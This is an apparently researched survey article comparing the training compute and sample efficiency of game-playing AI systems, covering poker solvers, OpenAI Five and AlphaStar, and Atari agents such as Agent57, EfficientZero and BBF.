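| Cepheus (2015) | Two-player limit | 7.9 million | Stored strategy | Exploitability 0.986; beat website visitors by 170 ± 5 |
| Baby Tartanian8 (2016) | Two-player no-limit | 2 million | Stored strategy | Beat Slumbot by 36 ± 12 |
| DeepStack (2017) | Two-player no-limit | Over 1 million | One graphics card | Beat professionals over 44,000 hands, statistically significant |
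| Libratus (2017) | Two-player no-limit | About 15 million | 1,400 cores | Beat top professionals by 147 ± 77 |
| Slumbot (2018) | Two-player no-limit | 250,000 | Stored strategy | Lost to Modicum by 11 ± 9 |
| Modicum (2018) | Two-player no-limit | 700 | 4 cores | Beat Baby Tartanian8 by 6 ± 5 |
| Pluribus (2019) | Six-player no-limit | 12,400 | 28 cores | One copy beat five professionals by 48 ± 49; five copies beat one by 33 ± 29 |

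Modicum used about 2,900 times less compute before play than Baby Tartanian8 and about 360 times less than Slumbot, and it was at least as strong as both in head-to-head matches. The matches support treating these ratios as real compute multipliers. However, the developers of the other two programs may not have tried to minimise compute, and core-hours on different processors are not quite equivalent.

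Modicum also moved some of the work from preparation to play. It takes about 20 seconds per hand on four cores, or 80 core-seconds, while the older programs look up their moves. Modicum's total compute would match Baby Tartanian8's after about 90 million hands and Slumbot's after about 11 million. Bowling and colleagues' hypothetical 70-year lifetime of poker is 61 million hands.

Libratus used about 21,000 times as many core-hours as Modicum, but this ratio overstates the gain in efficiency because Libratus was probably the stronger program. It beat Baby Tartanian8 by 63 ± 28 mbb/g, about ten times Modicum's margin. Nobody knows how much compute Modicum's method would need to play as well as Libratus.

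DeepStack and Modicum played the same game, but they never played each other. The figure of over a million core-hours for DeepStack comes from Brown and colleagues, who were presenting a rival method. They do give a reason to expect a large difference in compute. DeepStack's network had to learn the value of equilibrium play for any set of beliefs about the cards, while Modicum only needed the value of good responses to one fixed strategy. Brown and colleagues estimate that in large games, finding an equilibrium takes about 1,000 times as much compute as finding a best response.

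Pluribus used about 1,200 times fewer core-hours than Libratus, but that ratio isn't a compute multiplier because the two programs played different games against different people. With more than two players, a player using a Nash equilibrium strategy can still lose on average, because each player may pick a strategy from a different equilibrium. CFR also isn't certain to find an equilibrium in such games. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed only to beat strong humans.

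Even Pluribus's win against five professionals at a time is somewhat uncertain. It was statistically significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.028), but the two-sided interval in the table just includes zero, after a correction for luck that reduced the variance about ninefold. Still, Pluribus needed strikingly little compute, given that six-player poker is a much larger game.

Cepheus needed a strategy that almost no opponent could exploit. This is a much harder goal than winning matches, which was all the no-limit programs needed to do. Brown and colleagues think Modicum is much less exploitable than the programs it beat, but they measured exploitability only in the shorter game. The clearest evidence for better algorithms is therefore the comparison of CFR and CFR+, where both methods had to reach the same exploitability in the same game.

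### Methods since Pluribus

ReBeL, which Facebook researchers introduced in 2020, uses DeepStack's idea of valuing a situation by what the players believe about each other's cards. It produces its training examples by searching and playing against itself, much as AlphaZero does, whereas DeepStack learned from random poker situations. DeepMind's Student of Games, first described in 2021 under the name Player of Games, used a related method to play chess and Go as well as poker. Both were mainly attempts to make one method work for more games. They trained on specialised processors, so their compute is hard to compare with figures in core-hours.

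Researchers have also kept improving CFR. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018) shows that CFR+ does relatively badly in games where some actions are very costly mistakes. It addresses this by discounting early iterations, and one discounted version beat CFR+ in every game tested. Neural networks can also replace hand-made abstractions. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) reports results competitive with abstraction methods designed specifically for poker, and *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) adds discounting to this approach.

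*Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (2025), the main theoretical advance of that year, gives the first proof that a form of CFR can keep its total regret below a fixed limit however long it runs. The guaranteed error of the average strategy after T iterations then shrinks in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T, so a tenfold improvement takes ten times as many iterations instead of 100 times as many.

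This doesn't mean programs will need ten times less compute, because CFR+ already converged faster than 1/T in many games, despite its weaker guarantee. The proof mostly brings theory closer to what programmers had already seen. Showing a practical saving would take a comparison like the one Tammelin and colleagues ran, with both methods reaching the same exploitability.

Researchers are also studying when the latest strategy, rather than the average, approaches an equilibrium, as in *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2025). A program that can rely on its latest strategy doesn't have to store an average. Cepheus already used its latest strategy without a guarantee, because that strategy turned out to be less exploitable than the average. Researchers are also still studying why CFR+ is fast. *Why Alternation Speeds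 Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* (2026) examines the practice of updating one player at a time, which Tammelin had adopted twelve years earlier.

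## Have agents for Dota 2 and StarCraft II become cheaper to train?

The best-known agents for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II do no search, unlike chess, Go and poker programs. A neural network turns what the agent has seen into its next action, so nearly all the compute goes into training rather than play. In 2019 the first agents to play at a professional level needed months of training on large numbers of processors. OpenAI then retrained its Dota agent with a fifth of the compute, and other groups claimed to approach DeepMind's StarCraft agent with much less. It is hard to tell how much of either reduction came from better methods.

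### How OpenAI Five learned Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy a building in the other team's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and sees only the parts of the map near their own team. A game lasts about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which acted on every fourth frame, or about 20,000 times a game, compared with about 80 moves in a chess game.

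OpenAI simplified Dota 2 somewhat. Teams chose from 17 of the 117 heroes, and OpenAI removed items that let a player control several units at once. Fixed scripts decided the order in which heroes bought items. The agent also received its information as data instead of pixels, so it could take in everything at once, while a human has to click around the map.

Five copies of one network, with about 159 million parameters, controlled the five heroes. OpenAI trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method. Methods of this kind adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. The advantage A measures this: it is the reward that followed the action minus the reward the value function had predicted. PPO limits the size of each adjustment by maximising

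min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

Here r is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and clip keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the old policy chose a certain attack 10 percent of the time. If the attack went well, raising its probability above 12 percent in that round doesn't increase PPO's objective any further.

PPO needs fresh experience. In small experiments, using each sample two or three times roughly halved the speed of early training, and using it eight times could prevent the agent from ever playing competently. OpenAI therefore had to generate new games as fast as the network learned from them. The processors that updated the network accounted for only about 30 percent of the cost. Choosing actions in the training games and running those games each accounted for another 30 percent, and overheads made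 up the rest.

OpenAI Five trained for 180 days, spread over ten months. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. It then played 7,257 games against the public and won 99.4 percent. Excluding the 3,140 wins in which opponents abandoned the game, it won 99.0 percent.

By its match against OG, OpenAI Five had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days of training compute, counting only the network updates. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day.

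### Changing the agent during training

OpenAI kept changing the agent and the game during those ten months. Valve, which makes Dota 2, released new versions, and OpenAI added heroes, items and information for the agent to use. OpenAI switched to a new version of the game eight days before the match against OG.

Restarting training after every change would have taken too long, so OpenAI altered the trained network without changing how it played, then continued training. Berner and colleagues call this surgery. To add units to a layer, for example, OpenAI gave the new units random incoming weights and set their outgoing weights to zero. The enlarged network played exactly as before, and further training could gradually put the new units to use. OpenAI performed surgery more than twenty times. The largest change, in August 2018, increased the network from 44 million to 157 million parameters.

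After settling on a design, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game. Training ran from 18 May to 12 July 2019, according to the paper's appendix. (The main text gives 12 June as the end date, but also gives the duration as two months.) Rerun used 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days and won over 98 percent of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

Hernandez and Brown used the two totals to estimate a fivefold gain in efficiency:

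770 / 150 ≈ 5.1

A 5.1-fold reduction in compute over two months gives an efficiency doubling time of 60 × ln 2 / ln 5.1, or about 25 days. At that rate, the compute needed would fall about 25,000-fold in a year. Two months is also how long Rerun trained. Counting from the OG match to the end of Rerun gives 90 days and a doubling time of about 38 days.

The factor of five also compares agents of unequal strength. A 98 percent win rate corresponds to a lead of nearly 700 Elo points, so Rerun must have passed Five's level before using all 150 petaflop/s-days. By that reasoning, the ratio at Five's level is larger than five.

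### Was the fivefold saving algorithmic progress?

Most of the saving probably came from knowing the final design at the start. Both agents learned by PPO with self-play. Berner and colleagues list 15 dated changes to OpenAI Five. One enlarged the network, and the other 14 concerned the version of the game, its heroes and items, or what the agent could observe and do. By the time of a major game update in December 2018, Five had used about 600 of its 770 petaflop/s-days of training compute, so more than three-quarters of its training was on older versions of the game than the one it played against OG.

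Hernandez and Brown acknowledge that these changes to the game account for part of the extra compute, but say it is hard to determine how much. They also say that their method includes the compute for a final training run but not for development. This is a problem here because OpenAI Five was the development run for Rerun, so the ratio compares much of Rerun's development compute with the compute for its final run alone. In total, OpenAI had used at least 920 petaflop/s-days by the time it had Rerun.

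The saving is arguably still progress, because a team that has the final design can train a stronger agent for 150 petaflop/s-days, which nobody could have done in 2018. Other published gains also leave out development compute. KataGo's training total, for example, covers its main run but not its test runs. But a compute multiplier should compare two methods on the same task, and here both the task and the agent changed. A cleaner test would train the 2018 design from scratch on the 2019 game, with only the changes needed to make it run, but OpenAI reran only the final design.

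Surgery may have been the more useful advance, because it reduced the time and compute needed for development. If OpenAI had restarted training after each of twenty major changes, with each restart taking two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, the project would have taken 40 months and 3,000 petaflop/s-days. This overstates the savings from surgery, since a team that had to restart each time would have made fewer changes. Surgery also seems to have limited the agent's final skill, because OpenAI Five levelled off at a lower level than Rerun reached.

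Rerun used 150 petaflop/s-days partly because its developers chose large batches to finish sooner. Early in training, making the batch eight times larger cut the number of updates needed to reach the same skill by a factor of 2.5, so it took about 3.2 times as much compute. With the smaller batch, Rerun might have needed only about 50 petaflop/s-days, but five months instead of two. Berner and colleagues suspect that large batches help more later in training, which would make the saving smaller.

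### AlphaStar and its league

StarCraft II is usually a game between two players, who each build an economy and an army. Each picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, with different units and strategies. The paper *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017) introduced a version of the game for research, but the standard reinforcement learning agents it tested made no significant progress on the full game.

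Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, explain why trial and error fails. An agent that fights well with ground units will do worse when it first tries aircraft, and it is very unlikely to find by chance the thousands of steps needed to build and use them well. DeepMind's AlphaStar therefore first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 percent, and this alone put it above 84 percent of ranked players. During reinforcement learning, it received a penalty for straying from the imitation policy and sometimes earned rewards for following a human player's build order.

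In a smaller AlphaStar experiment on one map, an agent trained without human data reached an Elo rating of 149, compared with 936 for imitation alone and 1,540 for the full method. Human games therefore replaced a great deal of exploration, and AlphaStar's training compute does not include the effort people put into playing them. OpenAI Five trained without human games, though its designers chose rewards for intermediate steps such as collecting gold.

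Self-play has a particular weakness in StarCraft. Strategy A may beat B, and B may beat C, while C beats A, so an agent that only plays its latest self can go round in circles. DeepMind trained a league of twelve agents instead. For each race there was one main agent, one "main exploiter" that looked for weaknesses in the main agents, and two "league exploiters" that looked for strategies no agent in the league could beat. The league also kept old copies of its agents as opponents. Main agents played half their games against these copies, choosing opponent B with a probability proportional to

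(1 − probability of beating B)^p

Suppose p is 2 and an agent beats three old opponents 90, 50 and 20 percent of the time. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the agent plays the opponent it usually beats in about 1 percent of these games and the other two in about 28 and 71 percent.

Each of the twelve agents trained on 32 third-generation TPUs for 44 days, a total of about 46 TPU-years for the league. Running the games also took about 4,200 CPU cores per agent. The final agents played anonymously on the game's official online ladder and earned ratings of 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg, all at Grandmaster level and above 99.8 percent of ranked players. The agents were already in the top 0.5 percent after 27 days of training, and the remaining 39 percent of the compute raised them to about the top 0.15 percent.

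DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that professionals approved the playing conditions. The agent saw the map through a movable camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. The final ratings are based on 30 new games per race, played on four maps. Because opponents did not know who they were playing, the games did not test whether people could learn to exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

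### Cheaper StarCraft agents

The best-documented successor to AlphaStar is SCC, from the Chinese company inspir.ai. Wang, Song and colleagues (2020) claim that SCC reached top human performance with an order of magnitude less computation.

| | AlphaStar | SCC |
|---|---|---|
| Races | All three | Terran against Terran |
| Maps in matches with people | Four | One |
| Human games for imitation | 971,000 | 105,034 |
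| Games running at once, per agent | 16,000 | 1,000 |
| Steps processed per second, per agent | 50,000 | 800 |
| Longest training of an agent | 44 days | 58 days |
| Interface | Camera view, limit on actions | Direct access to game data, reaction delays only |
| Tests against people | Anonymous ladder games | 20 test games and 4 live games |

Each main AlphaStar agent processed about 47 times as many steps as SCC's longest-trained agent, based on training speed multiplied by duration. Wang and colleagues, however, report 200 years of play per AlphaStar agent against 30 per SCC agent, only about seven times as much. The 200 years may refer to the preliminary AlphaStar that played two professionals in January 2019. The final version's training speed implies about 1,100 years of play, given that each step was used twice and steps were 0.37 seconds apart on average. Either way, SCC used much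 less play per agent, but Wang and colleagues count games and steps and do not report total processor time or operations.

Some of the saving came from better design. SCC's policy and value networks shared most of their weights, and halving the width and height of its overview map cut the data per step by about half with almost no loss in accuracy. New exploiters could start as copies of the current main agent instead of the imitation agent, which shortened their training. Imitating 4,638 human games worked about as well as imitating all 105,034, and both networks peaked at slightly over 70 percent wins against the strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat. Larger batches and a final round of training on winning games by strong players raised this to 97 percent.

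SCC also had less to learn, because it handled only one pairing of races while AlphaStar handled six. Training for a single race would have needed only four of the twelve agents in AlphaStar's league, which alone would have cut its compute by two-thirds. SCC also benefited from direct access to the game data, since Vinyals and colleagues found that playing through the camera lowers performance. SCC beat the built-in opponents with other races and on unfamiliar maps, but an agent trained only by imitation could already win most games against the strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat.

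The evidence on SCC's strength is thin. It won 17 of 20 test games against four players, though at an earlier stage of training it lost two of five to the highest-rated one. The final version beat two professional champions 2–0 each in live matches, but an agent evenly matched with its opponents would win all four games about 6 percent of the time.

TStarBot-X narrows the task differently, by playing only Zerg. Wang and colleagues report that it did about as well as two Master-level players who did not specialise in that race. It also used hand-written rules. According to *Tstarbot-x*, a faithful copy of AlphaStar's methods failed with much less compute. This suggests that cheaper agents need some new methods as well as a smaller task, although errors in the copy could also explain the failure.

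The open-source project DI-star released a trained agent for Zerg against Zerg. ROA-Star, from 2023, gave its exploiters specific goals and trained its agents to model their opponents. Its developers claimed savings of orders of magnitude over AlphaStar. None of these agents has played AlphaStar in a published match, so the claims of equal or better strength are based on games against different people under different conditions.

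Smaller projects aim at a much lower level of play. *On Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Full-Length Game of StarCraft II* extracts common sequences of actions from expert games, which cuts the number of choices about tenfold, and trains against progressively harder opponents. *Applying Supervised And Reinforcement Learning Methods To Create Neural-network-based Agents* trains on one home computer with a single graphics processor. Its agent is somewhat competitive with scripted opponents but far weaker than the large-scale agents. These projects show how cheaply an agent can learn to play the full game, but not how cheaply it can reach AlphaStar's level.

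### Why there are so few clean comparisons

Anyone can download an old version of Stockfish and play it against a new one, but repeating OpenAI Five or AlphaStar would mean paying for months of training. OpenAI's Rerun, a Dota 2 agent, is a rare case of a laboratory repeating such a run, and it used only the newest design.

The games also keep changing. Dota 2 went through three major updates while OpenAI Five was training. Blizzard changed StarCraft II's set of ladder maps a few weeks before AlphaStar's tests, and DeepMind used the four maps that were still available instead of retraining. SCC played a later version of the game. An old agent may lose strength after an update even though its method is as good as before, so a fair comparison would have to keep the old version of the game running.

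OpenAI switched off OpenAI Five nine days after the match against OG, and both laboratories later put most of their effort into language models. Some recent StarCraft research has also turned to language models. *Adaptive Command* (2025), for example, uses them to adjust an agent's policy during play. Published training compute for large video-game agents from 2025 and 2026 is hard to find, and without it the comparison can't extend beyond the agents of 2019 to 2023.

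## How much play does an agent need to match human scores on Atari games?

Atari games never change and many research groups can afford to run them, so agents from different years are easier to compare on them than on Dota 2 or StarCraft II. Published figures for how much play an agent needs to match human scores range from under two hours to about 41 years. Part of that range comes from better methods, and the rest comes from different definitions of matching a human.

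### The benchmark and its finishing lines

The Arcade Learning Environment, introduced in 2013, lets programs play games made for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The agent receives screen images at 60 frames a second and usually chooses one action for every four frames. The standard benchmark has 57 games. Researchers train a separate agent for each game but normally use the same method and settings for all of them.

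Points mean different things in different games, so researchers convert each result to a human-normalized score:

human-normalized score = (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

In Breakout, random play scores 1.7 points and the human reference is 30.5, so an agent that scores 370.6 gets 1,281 percent.

The human reference comes from a professional games tester who practised each game for about two hours. In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) treat the tester's scores as a standard of reasonable play and note that they may understate what people can do. In Skiing, however, the tester scored −4,337, close to the best possible score of −3,272, so even a perfect run would earn a human-normalized score of only 108 percent.

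Researchers sum up the games in several ways:

- The mean is the average over all games.
- The median is the score in the middle of the ranking.
- The interquartile mean (IQM) drops the best and worst quarter of training runs and averages the rest.
- The strictest test asks whether the agent beats the human reference in every game.

These can give opposite answers for the same agent. BBF, a 2023 agent that learns from about two hours of play, has the following results on 26 of the games:

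| Summary | BBF's result | Has it matched the human? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 225% | Yes |
| IQM | 105% | Just |
| Median | 92% | Not quite |
| Games above the human reference | 12 of 26 | No |

Breakout, Demon Attack and Boxing account for nearly half of BBF's mean. The median is halfway between its scores for Bank Heist and Freeway, and would be the same if BBF had learned nothing in the twelve games below them. The IQM is less sensitive to single games, but an agent's IQM can still exceed 100 percent when it fails completely in a few games. Some papers therefore also report the optimality gap, the average amount by which scores fall short of 100 percent, with no credit for going above it. BBF's is 34 percent. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) reports all four measures.

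### Higher scores from more play

The deep Q-network (DQN) combined Q-learning with a convolutional network and a memory of past steps. In 2015 it trained on 200 million frames per game, or about 925 hours of play. On the same 26 games, its median human-normalized score was 96 percent and its mean was 220 percent.

DQN played one copy of the game. *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (2018) introduced Ape-X, in which many actors play separate copies and send their experience to a shared memory. Each actor assigns priorities to its experience so that a single learner can sample the most informative steps more often. The learner regularly sends its updated network back to the actors. R2D2 kept this arrangement and added a memory of earlier screens to the network. MuZero learned a model of each game and used it to search for good moves.

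Dorner collected the frames and training times for these agents:

| Agent | Frames per game | Equivalent play | Hardware | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 200 million | 39 days | One GPU | 9.5 days |
| Ape-X (2018) | 22.8 billion | 12 years | One GPU, hundreds of CPU cores | 5 days |
| R2D2 (2018) | 37.5 billion | 20 years | One GPU, hundreds of CPU cores | 5 days |
| MuZero (2019) | 20 billion | 11 years | 64 TPUs | 12 hours |
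| Agent57 (2020) | 90 billion | 48 years | Many actors, one learner | About 12 days at R2D2's speed |

The last training time is an estimate. Practice per game rose 450-fold in five years, while training time mostly fell. MuZero processed frames 1,900 times as fast as DQN, largely because it used newer chips and many more of them. Much of the progress in this period therefore came from faster practice rather than from learning more from each frame.

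Scores rose greatly, but not in every game. The table gives results from Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues on all 57 games. The capped mean counts any score above 100 percent as 100 percent.

| | R2D2 | MuZero | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,622% | 5,662% | 4,766% |
| Median | 1,936% | 2,382% | 1,933% |
| Capped mean | 94% | 90% | 100% |
| Games above the human reference | 52 | 51 | 57 |

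MuZero has the highest mean and median and the lowest capped mean. It reached 27,469 percent in Beam Rider but did no better than random play in Venture.

### Passing the human reference in every game

Most of the games that earlier agents failed at had one of two problems. In games such as Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye, a player may need hundreds of actions to earn the first point, so an agent that acts at random has nothing to learn from. In Skiing, each missed gate adds a five-second penalty, but the reward comes only at the end of the run, so the agent has to work out which of its many earlier actions caused the penalty.

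Agent57 builds on an agent called Never Give Up, which earns extra reward for seeing something new. The novelty reward depends on how unfamiliar a screen is within the current game and over the whole of training. One network learns 32 policies, and policy j receives

reward = game reward + β_j × novelty reward

A policy with a high β explores, while one with a β of zero plays only for points. Each policy also has its own discount factor γ. A penalty 1,000 actions away has a weight of about 0.00004 when γ is 0.99 and 0.90 when γ is 0.9999.

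Agent57 made three main changes:

**Separate networks for the two rewards.** Never Give Up, the predecessor of Agent57, used one network to estimate the sum of game and novelty rewards. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested this in a simple room where collecting a coin ended the game. The exploring policies learned to avoid the coin so they could keep visiting new squares, and when the novelty reward was large, the policy that should have collected the coin also struggled to do so. Using a separate network for each reward largely fixed this. It also raised Never Give Up's score in the Atari game Surround from the level of random play to nearly optimal.

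Never Give Up played all 32 policies equally often. Agent57 uses a controller that tracks each policy's recent scores and favours the ones doing well, while still trying the others. R2D2 could pass the human reference score in Skiing with the discount factor γ fixed at 0.9999, but that setting made it unstable in other games. The controller can choose a suitable γ for each game and change it during training.

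**Longer memory in training.** Agent57 learns from sequences of 160 steps instead of 80, which helped most in Solaris.

Agent57 passed the human reference in 51 of the 57 games within 5 billion frames. Skiing, the last game it passed, took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play, and this one game determines the figure for all 57.

Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, reached the same threshold within 390 million frames per game, about 75 days of play. Their agent, MEME, is a modified Agent57. The most important change concerns the target network, an older copy of the network that Q-learning agents use to calculate what their estimates should be. The copy keeps learning stable but slows it, because when the agent finds a rare reward, its estimates for earlier actions can't reflect that reward until the copy is updated.

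MEME calculates its targets with the current network instead of the copy. To keep learning stable, it ignores a correction if the current estimate is far from the copy's and the correction would push it further away. In tests on eight games, removing these two changes hurt performance most.

MEME also learns more from each piece of experience. It trains all 32 of its policies on that experience, while Agent57 trained only the policy that had produced it. MEME replays each piece about six times on average, more often than Agent57 did. It also scales errors so that policies with large rewards don't dominate training, uses a deeper network, and adds a separate policy output that smooths out sudden changes in which action looks best.

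The 200-fold saving is the ratio of 78 billion frames to 390 million. Across individual games, MEME's median saving in frames was 35-fold and its mean saving was 63-fold, with a range from 9-fold in Road Runner to 721-fold in Skiing. Kapturowski and colleagues tuned MEME's settings on eight games, including Skiing, Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, so the savings might be smaller in hard games it was not tuned on. Compute probably fell by much less than 200-fold, since MEME does more learning per frame.

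After 200 million frames, MEME beat the human reference in 54 games, compared with 49 for a version of MuZero trained on the same amount of play. But MuZero had the higher median human-normalized score, at 1,006 percent to MEME's 848 percent.

### Learning from two hours of play

Other researchers fixed the amount of practice and tried to raise the score. The Atari 100k benchmark allows 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. That is 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes of play per game, about as much practice as the human tester had.

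*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) introduced the benchmark and an agent called SimPLe. SimPLe learns to predict the next screen images from the agent's actions, then trains a policy inside the predicted video. Its median score was only 14 percent, but it learned faster than standard versions of two established agents, Rainbow and PPO, even when they had twice as much practice. A retuned Rainbow later did about as well as SimPLe.

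### How EfficientZero works

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first agent to pass the human reference on this benchmark in both mean and median score. EfficientZero makes three changes to MuZero, which did poorly with so little data (a median of 23 percent).

MuZero's model learns only from rewards, values and policies, which give little information per step. EfficientZero also trains the model to predict the hidden state computed from the real next screen, which gives the model hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step.

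MuZero predicts the reward at each step, so errors in timing build up. In Pong, for example, it is easy to see that a player who stands still will miss the ball, but hard to say on exactly which frame the point will be lost. EfficientZero predicts the sum of rewards over the next few steps instead of the timing of each one.

**Correcting for old experience.** MuZero estimates a position's value from the rewards that followed it in a stored game. If the agent has improved since then, those rewards reflect worse play. EfficientZero uses five real rewards from recent games but fewer from older ones, and runs a new search with its current network to estimate the value of what comes after them. It drops one reward for every 30,000 steps of age, so it uses three for a position that is 70,000 steps old.

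Ye and colleagues removed each change in turn:

| Version | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Full EfficientZero | 194% | 109% |
| Without the check against the next screen | 88% | 34% |
| Without predicting total reward | 148% | 55% |
| Without the correction for old experience | 148% | 84% |

EfficientZero trains on each position in its small store of experience about 300 times, over 120,000 updates of 256 positions each. It also runs a search of 50 simulations to refresh the training targets for nearly every position it samples. These searches total at least 1.5 billion simulations, compared with 5 million for choosing its actions. Training took 4 GPUs about 7 hours per game, or about 28 GPU-hours.

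### How BBF works

*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron et al., 2023) introduced BBF, an agent that reached a similar score without search. BBF uses Q-learning, like DQN, but makes 8 updates per step, while DQN makes one every four steps.

Simply making more updates tends to fail, because the network overfits to its earliest experience and then has trouble learning anything new. BBF avoids this with periodic resets, a technique from an earlier agent called SR-SPR. Every 40,000 updates, or about 20 times in a full run of 800,000, BBF replaces its last layers with random values and moves the earlier layers halfway towards random values. It keeps its stored experience, so the network can relearn from everything the agent has seen.

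BBF also changes its training targets within each cycle. Each target adds the real rewards from the next n steps to an estimate of the rewards after that. A large n spreads information about rewards quickly but makes the final value estimates less accurate. BBF starts each cycle with n at 10 and lowers it to 3 over the first 10,000 updates. Meanwhile, it raises the discount factor from 0.97 to 0.997, which extends how far ahead the agent considers rewards from about 2 seconds of play to about 22.

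BBF's network has 15 convolutional layers, compared with DQN's three, and each layer is four times as wide as in the standard version of that design. SR-SPR's performance collapsed when Schwarzer and colleagues enlarged its network in the same way, so size alone didn't produce the gain. BBF also shrinks its weights slightly at each update to reduce overfitting, and learns to predict its own future hidden states, much as EfficientZero does. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, ranks the larger network as the most important ingredient, followed by the extra updates and the resets.

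BBF's IQM was 105 percent, compared with 102 for EfficientZero and 63 for SR-SPR. The small lead over EfficientZero is not good evidence that BBF is the better player, because EfficientZero was run only three times per game and its scores can differ widely between runs. In Asterix, the three runs scored 18,422, 43,220 and 15,031 points. EfficientZero also has the higher median and beats the human reference in 14 games, two more than BBF. BBF's clear advantage is that it needs less hardware. It takes 10 hours on half of an A100, a data-centre GPU, while EfficientZero needs about 512 CPU cores just to keep its GPUs busy.

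Schwarzer and colleagues developed BBF on the 26 games, so they also tested it on the 29 other games in a 55-game set. They added sticky actions, which make the game repeat the previous action a quarter of the time. BBF roughly matched DQN on both groups of games with 1/500 as much data.

### World models and the results of 2025 and 2026

Several agents have followed SimPLe in practising inside a learned model, or world model, but they differ greatly in compute. IRIS, which predicts the game with a transformer, needs half an A100 for a week and has an IQM of 50 percent. When *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) retrained DreamerV3 and DIAMOND on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, DreamerV3 took 4 to 4.5 hours per game and DIAMOND took 145 to 150.

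*NASDAQ* (2026) reports an IQM of 54 percent for DreamerV3, 42 percent for its own newer Q-learning agent and 35 percent for an improved Rainbow. All three scores are far below what EfficientZero reached in 2021, so an agent's year of publication is a poor guide to its score on this benchmark.

The current leader is hard to name. In mid-2025, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) named *EfficientZero V2* (2024) as the leader, which extends EfficientZero to tasks with continuous actions, such as controlling robots. The 2025 paper compared its own agent only with world-model agents that don't search while playing, which excluded both EfficientZero V2 and BBF.

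Two papers from 2026 claim new records, but each claim depends on the methods chosen for comparison. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) reports the best IQM and optimality gap, using as its baseline Simulus, the previous leader among world models that represent the screen as a sequence of tokens. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reports the highest IQM and median among the methods it compares. Researchers also still build on BBF, and *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) combines it with an ensemble, which averages several value estimates to reduce their noise.

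### Fewer frames, more compute per frame

DQN, EfficientZero and BBF have fairly similar scores on the 26 games, so they show how the resources needed for that level have changed:

| | DQN | EfficientZero | BBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 220% | 194% | 225% |
| Median score | 96% | 109% | 92% |
| Frames per game | 200 million | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Updates per step | 0.25 | 1.2 | 8 |
| Examples per update | 32 | 256 | 32 |
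| Times the agent learns from each step | 8 | About 300 | 256 |
| GPU-hours per game | 228 (2015 GPU) | 28 | 5 (A100) |

Arithmetic operations are a fairer measure than GPU-hours for comparing the compute that BBF and DQN need. BBF needs 46 times fewer GPU-hours, but it ran on an A100, which is much faster than a GPU from 2015. DQN also probably left its GPU idle much of the time while it waited for the game.

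From the sizes of its layers, DQN's network needs about 19 million operations to process one input. BBF's needs about 1.7 billion. Each training example takes roughly four such passes: one to calculate the target and the equivalent of three to update the network. The totals are then:

DQN: 12.5 million updates × 32 examples × 4 passes × 19 million ≈ 3 × 10¹⁶ operations

BBF: 800,000 updates × 32 examples × 4 passes × 1.7 billion ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁷ operations

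By this count, BBF uses 500 times fewer frames than DQN but nearly 3,000 times more compute per frame, so its total compute is about six times higher. The true ratio is probably larger, because the estimate leaves out the extra passes BBF makes to predict its own hidden states. The gap is smaller when BBF makes 2 updates per step. At that setting, it matched DQN's final score on 55 games before 200,000 steps, using at most half as many updates as the full run.

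BBF is therefore a large advance in sample efficiency, but at DQN's level of play it probably isn't an advance in compute efficiency. Neither agent's designers were trying to minimise computation, so a different agent might do better on both measures.

### Learning rules found by machine

People designed the learning rules of all these agents. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) describes a rule found by an automatic search. A neural network replaced the usual update formula and determined how an agent should change after each experience. The researchers used this network to train many agents on simple tasks and adjusted it so that the agents would earn more reward. Agents trained with the resulting rule beat the human reference in 14 Atari games, although the search had used no Atari games. Overall, they still performed worse than agents trained with A2C, a standard policy-gradient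 method.

*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, October 2025) took this much further by running the search on complex environments, including the Atari games themselves. It reported that the discovered rule outperformed existing hand-designed rules on the Atari benchmark. Because the search had used those games, this result is weaker evidence of a generally better rule than a result on unfamiliar games would be. A full account of the rule's efficiency would also include the compute used for the search.

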